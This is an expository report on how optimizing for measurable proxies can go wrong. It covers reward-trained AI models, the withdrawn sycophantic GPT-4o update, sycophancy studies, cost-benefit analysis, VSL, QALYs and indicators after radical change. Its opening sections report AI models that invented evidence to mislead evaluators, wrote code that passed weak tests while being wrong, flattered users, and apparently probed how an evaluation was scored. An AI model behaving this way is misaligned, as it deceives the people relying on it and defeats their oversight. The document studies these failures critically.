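After training, the question-answering model invented more believable evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so evaluators had to rely on a few simple tests, which the code usually passed. In one example, an incorrect program from the trained model passed all of an evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of a more thorough set. The original model's program passed 58.3% of the thorough set, although programs like it often failed an evaluator's first test.

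Nobody had asked either model to mislead people. Wen and colleagues also trained models on whether their answers were correct, and these models became more accurate and misled evaluators far less often. The flawed measure therefore seems to have caused most of the problem. The time limits probably made it worse, since three minutes is very little for a passage of several thousand words. The correct answers came from people who had no time limit. The commission could take months, but it would have no correct answers to check against.

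### The update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because it flattered users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. "Sycophancy" is the usual term for such excessive agreement.

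OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. It believes that this and several other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. An OpenAI forum post, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), quotes the company's earlier explanation that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

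Before the release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more worried about tone and style than about sycophancy. No evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back a model with good results because of a few people's impressions. It released the model, and later said this was "the wrong call".

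OpenAI has since promised to block releases over qualitative concerns even when the numbers look good. That is sensible, but one case cannot show how often testers' impressions are right, because nobody publishes reports about vague concerns that prove unfounded. The testers also had an advantage over the commission because they could talk to the model and understand its replies. OpenAI noticed the problem within a few days of the release.

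### What flattery does to judgment

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that chatbot flattery changes how people judge their own behaviour. They first compared advice from 11 AI models, including GPT-4o, with human advice. The models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. When Reddit users had agreed that someone was in the wrong, the models still took that person's side in 51% of cases. The Decoder describes one of these cases, in which someone had left rubbish hanging on a tree in a park without bins. GPT-4o called their intention to clean up "commendable".

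Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in total. In the first two, people imagined themselves in a conflict and read a reply that either supported or criticized what they had done. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a supportive or critical chatbot. The table compares people who received support with those who received criticism.

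| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, friendly or neutral tone | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

People nevertheless rated the quality of the supportive replies 9% to 15% higher. In the live chat, they also trusted the supportive chatbot more and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. Many called it objective or honest. People trusted a reply less when it was labelled as AI-written, but the reply influenced their judgment just as much.

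These experiments compared support with criticism and had no neutral condition, so part of the difference may come from criticism making people more apologetic. In a 2025 preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues also say that they chose ambiguous conflicts for the live chat. Some of those participants may have been in the right, in which case being less willing to apologize did no harm. The imagined conflicts are clearer evidence of harm, because Reddit users had judged the person to be in the wrong. In either case, a developer who looked only at the ratings would have preferred the chatbot that made people surer of themselves.

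### How users rate worrying conversations

Participants in an experiment know they are being studied. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, instead used AI to classify 1.5 million real conversations with Claude, the chatbot made by Anthropic, where Sharma and McCain work. They looked for ones that could give people false beliefs, replace their moral judgment with the AI's or lead them to hand over important personal decisions. They call this "disempowerment potential" because they usually could not see what happened to the person afterwards. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a serious risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300.

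They examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Those with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

The pattern changed when there were signs of actual harm. Some users had sent messages that Claude wrote for them and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Conversations in which people had acted or made judgments against their own values received far fewer thumbs-up ratings than average. But when people had come to believe something false, ratings were still above average. Users mark down harm they notice, and people who hold a false belief usually do not know it is false.

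Sharma and colleagues connect their work to Christiano's "You get what you measure", which they interpret as describing a future where people can no longer see the world accurately or judge it by their own values. The commission could expect a similar split in its life satisfaction surveys. People in the reorganized country would report losses they regretted, but their scores might rise if the plan left them with a comforting, mistaken picture of their society.

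Whether these conversations were bad for people cannot be judged from ratings alone, because some people may want to hand over decisions. Users also choose which conversations to rate, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different answer. Training does not necessarily reproduce users' preference. In another test, Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt a model into disempowering answers, then selected answers using a reward model trained to favour helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Stronger selection did not much change how common disempowering answers were. The reward model avoided most of the bias in users' raw ratings, but it gave no real protection against disempowering answers.

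### A planner that sets taxes

The commission's planner would reorganize a country, and the AI Economist, a system from Salesforce Research, is a closer match for it than chatbots that answer individuals, because it chooses policies to raise a social indicator. *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulated world where four or ten AI agents gather materials, trade and build houses. An AI planner sets income tax rates at the start of each of ten simulated years, and the revenue goes back to the agents in equal shares. The agents learn to earn as much as they can for as little work as possible, while the planner learns which tax rates raise the indicator most.

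One of the planner's goals was

social welfare = equality × productivity.

Suppose equality runs from 0, when one agent has everything, to 1, when all have the same. An economy with equality of 0.5 and production of 1,000 scores 500. If higher taxes raised equality to 0.7 and cut production to 800, the score would rise to 560. Like the composite indices, this formula sets a rate at which one good can replace another, so a society can become a fifth poorer and still score higher if equality rises enough.

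In one simulated world with four agents, the planner scored 12% higher than a well-known tax formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. An earlier paper, *The AI Economist* (2020), reported an improvement of 16%. The agents learned to game the taxes, but the planner still scored higher than the formula. In a much simpler economy where the Saez formula is optimal, the planner found almost the same tax rates, which is good evidence that the method works.

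The simulated agents care only about money and avoiding work. They have no families, health, friendships or politics, so the planner could not have damaged any of these. Equality times productivity counts what the agents earn but not how hard they work, though they can partly protect themselves by working less when it stops being worthwhile. Zheng and colleagues also tested a goal that includes the burden of work, and the planner beat the Saez formula by 8% on that too.

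They warn against applying their results to any real economy, because the simulation omits many of the choices and costs that real people face. The commission would have a similar problem with its planner's forecasts, because a simulation can show that a plan raises an indicator but cannot show the loss of a good that nobody included in it.

### From conversations to whole societies

Evidence from chatbots may understate the commission's problem. Most raters in these studies understood the subject, such as a short program or a quarrel with a friend, and could have found more mistakes with more time or another opinion. The conversations were also short, whereas a thirty-year plan could change what people know and want before anyone asks them whether they are satisfied. Tampering may also become more of a concern. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that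 agents in an evaluation had tried to find out how it was scored.

In other ways the comparison may be too pessimistic. A thumbs-up is a quick reaction to one answer, while national surveys ask people about their lives as a whole. Those survey ratings have predicted people's behavior reasonably well. A commission would also hear from opponents of the plan, whereas a chatbot user usually hears only from the chatbot.

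A national survey of life satisfaction would also cover people affected by chatbot conversations they took no part in. When a chatbot persuades someone not to apologize, the other person in the quarrel is also harmed but can't rate the conversation. Both could answer the survey, so it might reflect the harms people do to each other better than chatbot ratings do.

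## Cost-benefit analysis, QALYs and the value of a statistical life in regulation

Governments have used formulas to approve plans for about ninety years, far longer than developers have trained chatbots on ratings. Officials add up a proposal's gains and losses in money, or divide a medicine's cost by the health it produces, and compare the result with a fixed standard. They have mostly applied these formulas to things like dams, exhaust filters and cancer drugs, whose effects they could broadly understand.

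### Gains that exceed losses

In 1936 the US Congress allowed the federal government to pay for flood control where "the benefits to whomsoever they may accrue" exceeded the estimated costs. The U.S. Code's section on flood control still contains this wording. The Army Corps of Engineers, which Porter described as needing to defend its dams, had to apply this test in practice.

Under this test it does not matter who gains. Suppose a dam spares farmers $50 million in flood damage and costs taxpayers and displaced families $30 million. The dam passes even if the families receive nothing. The US Environmental Protection Agency's guide *Mortality Risk Valuation* gives the usual justification, that the winners could in principle compensate the losers and still come out ahead. Nobody has to pay the compensation, and the guide accepts that analysts need other information about who wins and loses.

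The cost-benefit test has limited legal force. Presidents have required or encouraged agencies to use it since the early 1980s, and agencies must formally analyze rules that would affect the economy by $100 million or more. But EPA notes that only one federal environmental law, the Safe Drinking Water Act, explicitly calls for such an analysis, and that some laws prohibit it. Officials are supposed to weigh the result alongside ethics, law and practicality. The commission could in principle do the same, but it can hardly weigh the ethics of a plan without some idea of what the plan would do to people.

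Analysts also have to compare effects in different years. They usually discount later ones, because money invested today earns interest and because people tend to prefer benefits sooner. At a yearly rate r, a benefit B that arrives after t years counts as

B ÷ (1 + r)^t.

American agencies commonly discount future costs and benefits at annual rates of 3% and 7%. A loss of $1 million thirty years from now counts as $412,000 at 3% and $131,000 at 7%. The same loss a century from now counts as $52,000 at 3% and about $1,150 at 7%. Germany's planted forests took roughly a century to show their damage. A planner could therefore improve a plan's score by delaying the harm, without hiding anything.

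### Putting a value on small risks

If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. This amount is called the value of a statistical life (VSL). Because it is not the price of any particular person's life, the EPA once proposed renaming it the "value of mortality risk reduction".

Many estimates of the value of a statistical life (VSL) come from wages. If a job with an extra 1-in-10,000 yearly risk of death pays $1,400 more than a similar safer job, the implied VSL is $14 million. This assumes that workers know the risk and could have found other work. Some researchers instead use surveys that ask people what they would pay for more safety. EPA's standard figure, $7.4 million in 2006 dollars, comes from 21 wage studies and five survey studies.

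*HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley, 2026) gives a central VSL of $14.1 million for the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), with a low estimate of $6.6 million and a high estimate of $21.5 million. The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021, since updated) gives $14.2 million for 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. The two departments' central figures are close, but the HHS high estimate is more than three times the low one, so the choice of estimate can determine whether a rule passes a cost-benefit test.

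Agencies usually apply the same value of a statistical life (VSL) to everyone. According to the Congressional Research Service's *How Agencies Monetize “Statistical Lives” Expected to Be Saved By Regulations*, the White House budget office advised agencies in 2003 not to vary the VSL by age. The Consumer Product Safety Commission departed from this in 2024 by valuing children's lives at about twice the adult figure. It dropped the policy in February 2026, citing, among other reasons, the appearance of inflating benefits to support the outcomes it wanted (Consumer Product Safety Commission, 2026).

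### QALYs and the English threshold

The VSL treats all deaths alike, while the quality-adjusted life year (QALY) also counts illness and how long people live. Kearsley reports that an average 40-year-old American can expect to live another 40.7 years, or 33.6 QALYs after adjusting for poor health.

Researchers get the weights by asking people to make trade-offs. In the time trade-off method, someone imagines living ten years with a condition and says how many years in full health would be equally good. An answer of eight years gives the condition a weight of 0.8. In a standard gamble, the person gives the highest risk of immediate death they would accept for a cure, and a risk of 20% also gives a weight of 0.8. Health agencies often have patients describe things such as their mobility, pain and mood in a short questionnaire, then apply weights from a sample of the general public, most of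 whom have never lived with the condition.

England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) comes closer than American regulators to deciding by formula. It divides a drug's extra cost over the current treatment by the extra QALYs it provides, so a drug that costs £64,000 more and adds two QALYs costs £32,000 per QALY. Until recently, according to DIA Global Forum's *NICE Methods Changes* (2026), NICE would normally recommend a drug below £20,000 per QALY, consider factors such as uncertainty and innovation between £20,000 and £30,000, and judge anything above £30,000 not cost-effective.

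In April 2026 the range rose to between £25,000 and £35,000, so the £32,000 drug could now be approved. NICE expects the change to add three to five medicines a year to the roughly 70 treatments it already recommends. For extremely rare diseases it uses a separate range of £100,000 to £300,000.

In *Medical Treatments*, a written answer to Parliament, the health minister Zubir Ahmed (2026) said that the new threshold was in line with commitments in a trade deal with the United States. Health economists objected that the threshold should depend on what else the health service could do with the money. Vallejo-Torres, Edney and colleagues (2026), in *Politicised Changes to the NICE Threshold Risk Making Cost-Effectiveness Analysis Performative*, cite research finding that existing services produce an extra QALY for about £13,000. At that rate, paying for the drug at £32,000 per QALY gains its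 patient two QALYs, while other patients lose nearly five and rarely learn of the loss.

Vallejo-Torres and colleagues add that the original range was not based on evidence about these losses either. NICE chose it by judgement, before such evidence existed. The government argues that higher prices will attract investment and speed up access to new medicines. This may be true, but it is a different aim from getting the most health out of the budget, so even a rigorous formula can depend on a number that politicians chose for other reasons.

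The price officials put on a QALY also depends on what they use it for. The American health department's central value is $726,000 with discounting at 3%, more than ten times NICE's upper limit. The American figure estimates what people would pay for health, while NICE uses its threshold to share out a limited budget. If the commission's planner reported a plan's benefits in QALYs, the members would have to choose between these two kinds of price before converting the total into money.

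### Why the numbers only fit small changes

We cannot infer what people would pay to escape certain death from what they would pay for a small reduction in their risk of dying. Someone who would give $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk may not have $10 million to save their own life, and may refuse to give up their life for any sum. EPA says its regulations typically reduce people's risk by at most 1 in 1,000 a year. A plan that changed everyone's chance of survival by 1 in 10 would be far outside that range.

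Market prices have a similar limit. An irrigation scheme that adds 1% to a country's wheat harvest barely affects the price of wheat, so analysts can value the extra grain at the market price. If the harvest grew tenfold, the price would collapse, and the old and new prices would give very different values for the extra grain. When prices move this much, the compensation test can approve a change and then, once it has happened, approve reversing it, as the economist Tibor Scitovsky showed in 1941.

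The VSL would also rise if income rose ninefold. The health department assumes that the VSL grows in proportion to income, which would take it from $14.1 million to $127 million. But Kaplow, in *The Value of a Statistical Life*, reports estimates from labour and product markets in which a 1% rise in income raises the VSL by only 0.5% to 0.6%. On those estimates, the same plan would raise the VSL to between $42 million and $53 million. Analysts who agreed on how many lives the plan would save could still disagree by a factor of two or three about what its safety improvements were worth.

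### Growth against the risk of extinction

Some economists have applied these tools to advanced AI anyway, replacing fixed prices with an explicit formula for how much consumption matters to people. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how large a risk of human extinction would be worth taking for faster growth. This is the economist Charles Jones, who devised the welfare measure described earlier with Peter Klenow. A person's utility in a year is

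u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) ÷ (1 − γ), or ū + log c when γ = 1,

where c is consumption and being dead has a utility of zero. The constant ū sets how good life is compared with death. The parameter γ (gamma) determines how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When γ is 1, doubling someone's consumption always adds the same amount of utility, however rich they are. When γ is above 1, each doubling adds less than the one before, and utility can never exceed ū.

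In the simpler of two models, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Society should keep using it as long as

1% × v(c) ≤ 10%,

where v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. A VSL of about $10 million spread over 40 remaining years comes to $250,000 a year, or roughly six times the average American's consumption. So v(c) starts at 6, and society should stop when it reaches 10.

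With γ = 1, v(c) rises only as fast as the logarithm of consumption. It reaches 10 after 40 years, when people are 55 times richer and the total risk of extinction is about one in three. With γ = 2, v(c) rises much faster, and society should stop using AI after four and a half years, when consumption is up by 57% and the total risk is 4%. If the annual risk doubled to 2%, society should not use AI at all in either case.

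In the second model, the risk occurs only once, when society adopts the technology. The table gives the highest chance of extinction that Jones finds worth accepting when the alternative is ordinary growth of 2% a year.

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

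With γ = 2, utility is 6 today and can never exceed 7, so even infinite consumption is a modest gain. Additional years of life do not lose value as they accumulate, as additional consumption does. Halving the death rate would double life expectancy in the model from 100 to 200 years, and the chance of such a gain can offset a risk of death.

This matters for the commission, whose plan would raise life expectancy from 82 to 140. Jones also gives a simplified example in which the same number of people are born each year and every year of life counts equally, however far in the future. Doubling life expectancy then justifies a 50% risk of extinction, and raising it from 82 to 140 would justify a risk of 1 − 82/140, or about 41%, which few people would vote for. Jones points out that his models treat a 10% chance of human extinction like the certain death of 10% of the population, and that many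 people consider extinction worse.

The commission's forecast of income can illustrate how much the acceptable risk of extinction depends on γ. Suppose the plan immediately and permanently raised consumption to nine times today's level, rather than leaving it unchanged, and had no effect on life expectancy. With Jones's utility function and a starting value of 6, the highest acceptable risk would be 40% if γ were 0.5, 27% if it were 1, 13% if it were 2 and 8% if it were 3.

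Existing evidence does little to narrow this range. Kaplow reports that studies of financial behaviour put γ above 1 and often much higher. But a high γ implies that the VSL should rise equally steeply with income, and the estimates of 0.5 to 0.6 contradict this. Even a γ somewhat below 1 is hard to reconcile with them. People seem to treat risk differently when they invest and when they choose a job, and nobody has observed how they choose when the risk is to all of humanity.

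It is also unclear whether one person's γ is the right number to use. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, warn that such models use a typical individual's attitude to consumption to settle how much extinction risk humanity should accept. They add that a few people with an unusually high tolerance for risk may actually make the decision. Jones does not claim to have found the answer. He prefers values of γ above 1 partly because lower values would justify accepting almost any risk for infinite consumption, which he finds unappealing, so his choice of formula rests partly on an intuition about the outcome.

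*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, a later paper by Jones (2025), estimates what society should pay for safety. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. Most of the uncertainty lies in how much risk the money would remove. If 1% more spending cut the risk by 0.01% of its level, a rough calculation suggests that society should spend about 1.8% of GDP a year. The full model, with his main assumptions, gives 15.8%. Spending at least 1% is worthwhile in most of the cases he tries, even when he leaves out future generations. This conclusion is more robust than an exact cutoff for acceptable risk, because it only requires that society should spend more than a small amount.

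### Objections to pricing life

In *Priceless* (2004), the economist Frank Ackerman and the law professor Lisa Heinzerling reject cost-benefit analysis altogether. They argue that life and nature have no meaningful price, and that a VSL leaves out morally important facts, such as whether people chose a risk or a company imposed it on them. They also think discounting makes serious harm to later generations look trivial. They prefer laws that require polluters to use the best available controls.

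The legal scholar Cass Sunstein defends the VSL in *The value of a statistical life: some clarifications and puzzles* (2013). He argues that regulators are valuing reductions in risk, which people already pay for when they buy safer cars. If people would pay at most $100 to remove a risk, a rule that charges them $200 for it leaves them worse off by their own judgment. Poorer people would pay less, which seems to make their safety count for less. Sunstein replies that a redistributive income tax is a better remedy for unjust inequality than regulation. He concedes that in a country without such a tax, regulators might do good by using a higher value than the people they protect would pay.

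Sunstein's defence works well for car safety, where the people who benefit also pay and roughly understand the choice. It works less well when a company's neighbours bear the risk. It is much weaker for the commission's plan, because it rests on respect for people's own trade-offs, and nobody has yet made trade-offs among the things the plan would bring.

Disability advocates have a separate objection, that QALYs give less value to extending a disabled person's life. Suppose two patients would each live ten more years with a drug and die without it. One would be in full health and gain ten QALYs. The other is paralysed and would gain only six if the weight for that condition is 0.6. At £30,000 per QALY, a health service could justify spending £300,000 on the first patient and £180,000 on the second. The paralysed patient may also think that 0.6 is too low.

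Defenders reply that the same weights favour treatments that improve disabled people's health, because a low starting weight leaves more to gain. That is true, but it does not help someone whose disability has no treatment and who needs a drug for something else. One alternative, the equal value of life years gained, counts each added year equally for all patients, but does not give extra credit for making those years healthier. Another, health years in total, scores longer life and better health separately and adds the two. This avoids that problem but requires a new threshold. The American research body that popularized the equal-value measure reports it alongside QALYs, so readers can see when the choice of measure changes the conclusion.

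### A benefit without a number

In January 2026 EPA stopped putting a money value on the health benefits of reducing ozone and fine-particle pollution, starting with its analysis of a rule on gas turbines, which drive many power plants. EPA (2026) wrote that its past estimates had given the public "a false sense of precision". It had often multiplied tons of pollution by a national average benefit per ton, although the harm per ton depends on weather, chemistry and how many people live nearby. EPA also considers the health effects uncertain where the air is already fairly clean. It says it will resume valuing these benefits once it is confident enough in the modelling.

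By its own account, these two pollutants had provided most or all of the monetized benefits of many air rules. The table shows what remained in the turbine analysis for 2025 to 2032, with tons totaled over the period.

| Effect | What the analysis reports |
|---|---|
| Cost of stricter limits on some turbines | $15.5 million to $19.4 million |
| Savings from looser limits on others | $21.5 million to $106.4 million |
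| Nitrogen oxides, which help to form both pollutants | Between 765 tons less and 220 tons more |
| Ammonia, which helps to form fine particles | 166 tons more |
| Early deaths, asthma attacks and hospital visits | A description in words |

EPA concludes from the first two rows that the rule saves money, but that total leaves out the rule's effects on health. The Regulatory Review's *Valuing and Devaluing Regulatory Benefits* (2026) argues that EPA in effect gave the health benefits no monetary value. *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, from the research group Resources for the Future, also objects that the analysis considers only costs to industry. Several environmental groups, including the Environmental Defense Fund, have petitioned EPA to reconsider and strengthen the rule.

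EPA's doubts about average benefits per ton are reasonable, but it did not apply the same standard to costs. It assumes that companies will build between two and four of the newer turbines every five years, relies on a sample that may not be representative, and acknowledges that some of its cost estimates are probably too high. Yet it still reports costs in dollars, with ranges. It also counts fuel savings over each turbine's 30-year life, while its table of emissions stops in 2032. Savings are largest when companies build four turbines, which is also when nitrogen oxide pollution rises.

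E&E News' *EPA drops consideration of life-saving impacts from air pollution rule* reports that a 2024 proposal for these turbines would have brought health benefits of up to $670 million. That proposal was stricter than the final rule, so the figure does not show what the final rule left out. The expected changes in emissions are small, and a full analysis might have led to the same decision. The case also does not prove that a missing number led officials to neglect health, since an administration that already wanted looser rules had a reason to remove the number. This possibility is just as troubling for the commission, because a planner that could choose which effects were too uncertain to quantify could improve a plan's total without making any false forecasts.

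### Procedures that could carry over

As a safeguard suggested by regulators' experience, an analyst can report a range instead of a single figure and check whether the decision changes within it. A plan that passes at VSLs of $6.6 million and $21.5 million, and at both discount rates, deserves more confidence than one that passes only with a favourable combination of VSL and discount rate. In Jones's models, the same check would have shown readers at once that the answer depended on γ.

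Agencies can also set their values before they see a proposal. The health department publishes its figures every year for use across its rules, which leaves less room to adjust them to favour a particular rule. This protects only against adjustments by analysts, since a government can still change the standard, as the change in NICE's threshold shows. The commission could at least require a public explanation for any later change.

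Another safeguard is to keep effects in their natural units when their money value is in dispute. EPA could have estimated a range of early deaths without deciding what each was worth. When effects can't be quantified even in natural units, American guidance recommends listing them and calculating how large an effect would have to be to reverse the verdict, which is called a break-even analysis. The turbine rule saves between $6 million and $87 million overall. At $14.1 million per statistical life, the savings would disappear if the rule caused between one and six additional deaths. Experts could then debate whether that was likely, instead of having only a written description of asthma beside a table of dollar amounts.

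The commission could treat its own doubts this way. If members learned that adults would rarely see their parents, they could ask how much of the forecast rise in income people would give up to prevent it. For losses that nobody can name, they could at best require a plan to pass by a wide margin, as engineers build bridges to carry more than the expected load. Engineers set that margin from experience with bridges that failed, but the commission would have to guess.

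## Indicators that lose their meaning after radical change

A wide safety margin protects the commission if life under the plan turns out somewhat worse than forecast, but not if every forecast comes true and the indicators no longer measure what they did when the members voted. Past statistics contain few clear cases of indicators losing their meaning, partly because people's basic needs have changed slowly. The price of light is a well-documented case that comes close.

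### The price of light

Price indices become less reliable when one product replaces another. The BBC's *Why the falling cost of light matters* gives the example of travel from Lisbon to Luanda, which once took months by sailing ship and now takes hours by plane. If passengers willingly pay twice as much to fly, it would be odd to record that the journey has doubled in price.

*Do Real-Output and Real-Wage Measures Capture Reality?* (Nordhaus, 1996) avoided this problem by pricing light itself instead of the candles, oil or electricity people bought. Nordhaus burned wood and lamp oil and measured the light with a light meter. The BBC reports that sixty hours of gathering and chopping wood would produce as much light as a modern bulb gives in 54 minutes. By 1990, sixty hours of paid work bought ten years of light from a modern bulb, and compact fluorescent bulbs soon raised that to 52 years.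 According to HumanProgress, Nordhaus put efficiency at about 0.06 lumens per watt for a sesame-oil lamp, 2.6 for an electric bulb of 1883 and 68 for a compact fluorescent bulb of 1992.

Traditional indices missed most of this progress. Nordhaus found that they overstated the growth in the price of light since the early nineteenth century by a factor of 900 to 1,600, or roughly 3.5% to 4% a year.

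Light is an extreme case. In 1996 the Boskin Commission, a panel of economists appointed by the US Senate Finance Committee, estimated that the American consumer price index overall overstated inflation by 1.1 percentage points a year. Gordon (2006), in *The Boskin Commission Report*, explains that new products and better quality accounted for slightly over half of this. Mobile phones, for instance, entered the index a decade or more after they reached the market, when their price had already fallen by at least 80%. Gordon also found that the index had understated inflation in clothing and rents for much of the twentieth century. An error of 1.1 points a year compounds to about 39% over thirty years, which is small compared with a ninefold rise in GDP.

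### Four questions for an indicator

Nordhaus could correct the record because a lumen is the same whether it comes from a fire or a bulb, and because people have always wanted light for much the same reasons. A reviewer can check whether another indicator is this stable by asking what it counts, whom it counts, what baseline it uses and how it is connected to a good life. The table gives the answers for the price of light and lists changes that would make even this unusually stable indicator lose its meaning.

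| Question | Answer for the price of light | A change that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| What is counted? | Lumen-hours | New eyes that see other wavelengths, since the lumen is defined by ordinary human vision |
| Who is counted? | People who buy lighting | A population made up mostly of digital minds |
| Against what baseline? | The hours of work needed to buy the light | An economy where nobody works for wages |
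| By what route is it tied to a good life? | People need light to read, work and meet after dark | People who can do all this without light |

### Judging by old tastes or new ones

People cannot choose between their own tastes before and after a change in the way they can choose between a candle and a bulb. Baqaee and Burstein (2023), in *Welfare and Output with Income Effects and Taste Shocks*, therefore hold tastes fixed when they compare two years. They ask how much a person's income in the earlier year would have to change to make that person as well off as in the later one. The answer can depend on which year's tastes they use.

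Suppose people spend money only on evenings with friends and on simulated company. Over thirty years incomes stay the same, but the price of an evening with friends quadruples and the price of simulated company falls to a quarter. People with today's tastes spend 80% of their income on friends and 20% on simulations, whatever the prices. By the end, tastes have reversed, and people spend 20% on friends and 80% on simulations. For simple preferences like these, living standards change by a factor of

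4^(s − f),

where s is the share of income spent on simulations and f is the share spent on friends. By today's tastes, the factor is 4^(−0.6), or 0.44. By the later tastes, it is 4^0.6, or 2.3. The same thirty years have either more than halved living standards or more than doubled them.

Chain-weighting does not ensure that real GDP keeps its meaning after radical change, because the spending weights change over time and the result depends on the order of events.

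| Method | Living standards after thirty years (start = 100) |
|---|---|
| Today's tastes throughout | 44 |
| Later tastes throughout | 230 |
| Chain-weighted, prices change before tastes | 44 |
| Chain-weighted, prices and tastes change together at a steady pace | 100 |
| Chain-weighted, tastes change before prices | 230 |

As in the string-quartet example, the chain-weighted results differ even though they have the same starting and end points. Baqaee and Burstein therefore consider real GDP an unreliable measure of welfare when tastes shift.

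Past shifts have distorted indicators less. In a 2021 version of the paper, Baqaee and Burstein report that American productivity, as usually measured, grew by 60% between 1947 and 2014. If rising incomes and changing tastes caused all of the move towards slow-growing industries, the figure relevant to welfare was 47%.

Baqaee and Burstein prefer the later tastes for comparisons with the past, because today's preferences matter more than past ones. They find the initial tastes more convenient for forecasts, since analysts already know today's spending and need not predict how tastes will change. But convenience is a weak reason for the commission to judge a society by the tastes of people who mostly won't live in it. Using the later tastes is riskier, because the planner could then raise its score by teaching people to like whatever had become cheap.

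Research on AI alignment has met the same difficulty. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) describes an AI system that influences a user, Alice, with results that would horrify her earlier self, and asks whether the system still counts as aligned. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that satisfying people's expressed preferences does not show whether a system respects people or shapes what they want. One possible test is how the change came about. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), people who change their minds through learning or reasoning may end up with better-informed preferences, but people whose values merely drift do not. The commission could give more weight to later tastes that people reached by reasoning, but figures on prices and spending do not record people's reasons.

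### Who is counted

An output of $1,000 trillion a year comes to $125,000 each for 8 billion humans, or about $1,240 each if 800 billion digital workers also count. Statisticians who agree on every price and sale could still disagree about average income by a factor of 100.

In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) imagines such a world in detail. Engineers scan human brains and run working copies, called ems, on computers. Employers copy the best workers as often as they like, so wages fall close to the cost of running an em. Biological humans can no longer earn wages, but their total wealth rises fast. Hanson expected ems to arrive before human-level AI software. Progress in AI now makes that order unlikely, but any digital mind that its owner can copy raises the same problems.

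If only biological humans count, this future looks excellent. The economist Bryan Caplan called it a very comforting vision in a 2016 Econlib post. In another post, he argued that losing interest in biological humans once trillions of ems exist makes sense only if ems are conscious. The two economists could accept the same forecast of output and still disagree about how well the average person lives.

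An average income of $1,240 might not mean poverty, either. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) expect digital minds to need far less than humans. They consider a case in which the energy that sustains one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year. If other costs followed the same ratio, a digital mind would cost 1/120 as much to support as a human, and $1,240 would support it as well as about $149,000 supports a human.

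Even the number of digital workers is open to dispute. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) ask whether an AI agent that makes seventeen copies of itself to speed up someone's internet connection is one agent or eighteen. In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, Shiller (2026) describes one model on one cluster of chips that acts as a virtual friend to a hundred people. Shiller would count a hundred individuals, but adds that counting computations or capacity for welfare would measure something else. The paper forecasts that there could be hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, though the estimate is uncertain by several orders of magnitude. It covers systems with traits such as stable goals and a consistent personality, whether or not they are conscious.

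Planners still face the choice if they add up welfare instead of averaging it. A total can rise because each mind gets more out of its resources or because there are more minds. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that Shulman and Bostrom do not distinguish these two possibilities. A planner that maximized total welfare could raise it just by making more copies of minds.

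The unemployment rate has the same weakness. It is the number of people looking for work divided by the labour force, which is everyone who has a job or is looking for one. Suppose 4 billion humans are looking for work and none can find it. The rate is 100% if only humans count, but about 0.5% (4 ÷ 804) if the 800 billion digital workers count too. If the humans then stop looking, they leave the labour force and the human rate becomes 0 ÷ 0, which is undefined.

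The link between employment and a good life would also have changed. Unemployment is a warning sign today because most people need wages to live. Hanson's humans live on their wealth, so even if their unemployment rate were 100%, the people looking for work might be comfortable and just want something to do.

### Life expectancy and QALYs

Life expectancy depends on counting deaths. If surgeons replace a person's body organ by organ over decades, nobody has to record a death. If a company destroys a brain while scanning it and then starts a digital copy, a registrar must decide whether someone has died. Hanson expects the earliest scans to destroy the brain. He also thinks digital copies could afford to save a backup at least every five minutes of experience, so a mind destroyed in a fire could restart with a few minutes missing. Life expectancy would collapse in the year that most people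 switched if registrars recorded each scan as a death, but it might rise to centuries if they recorded none.

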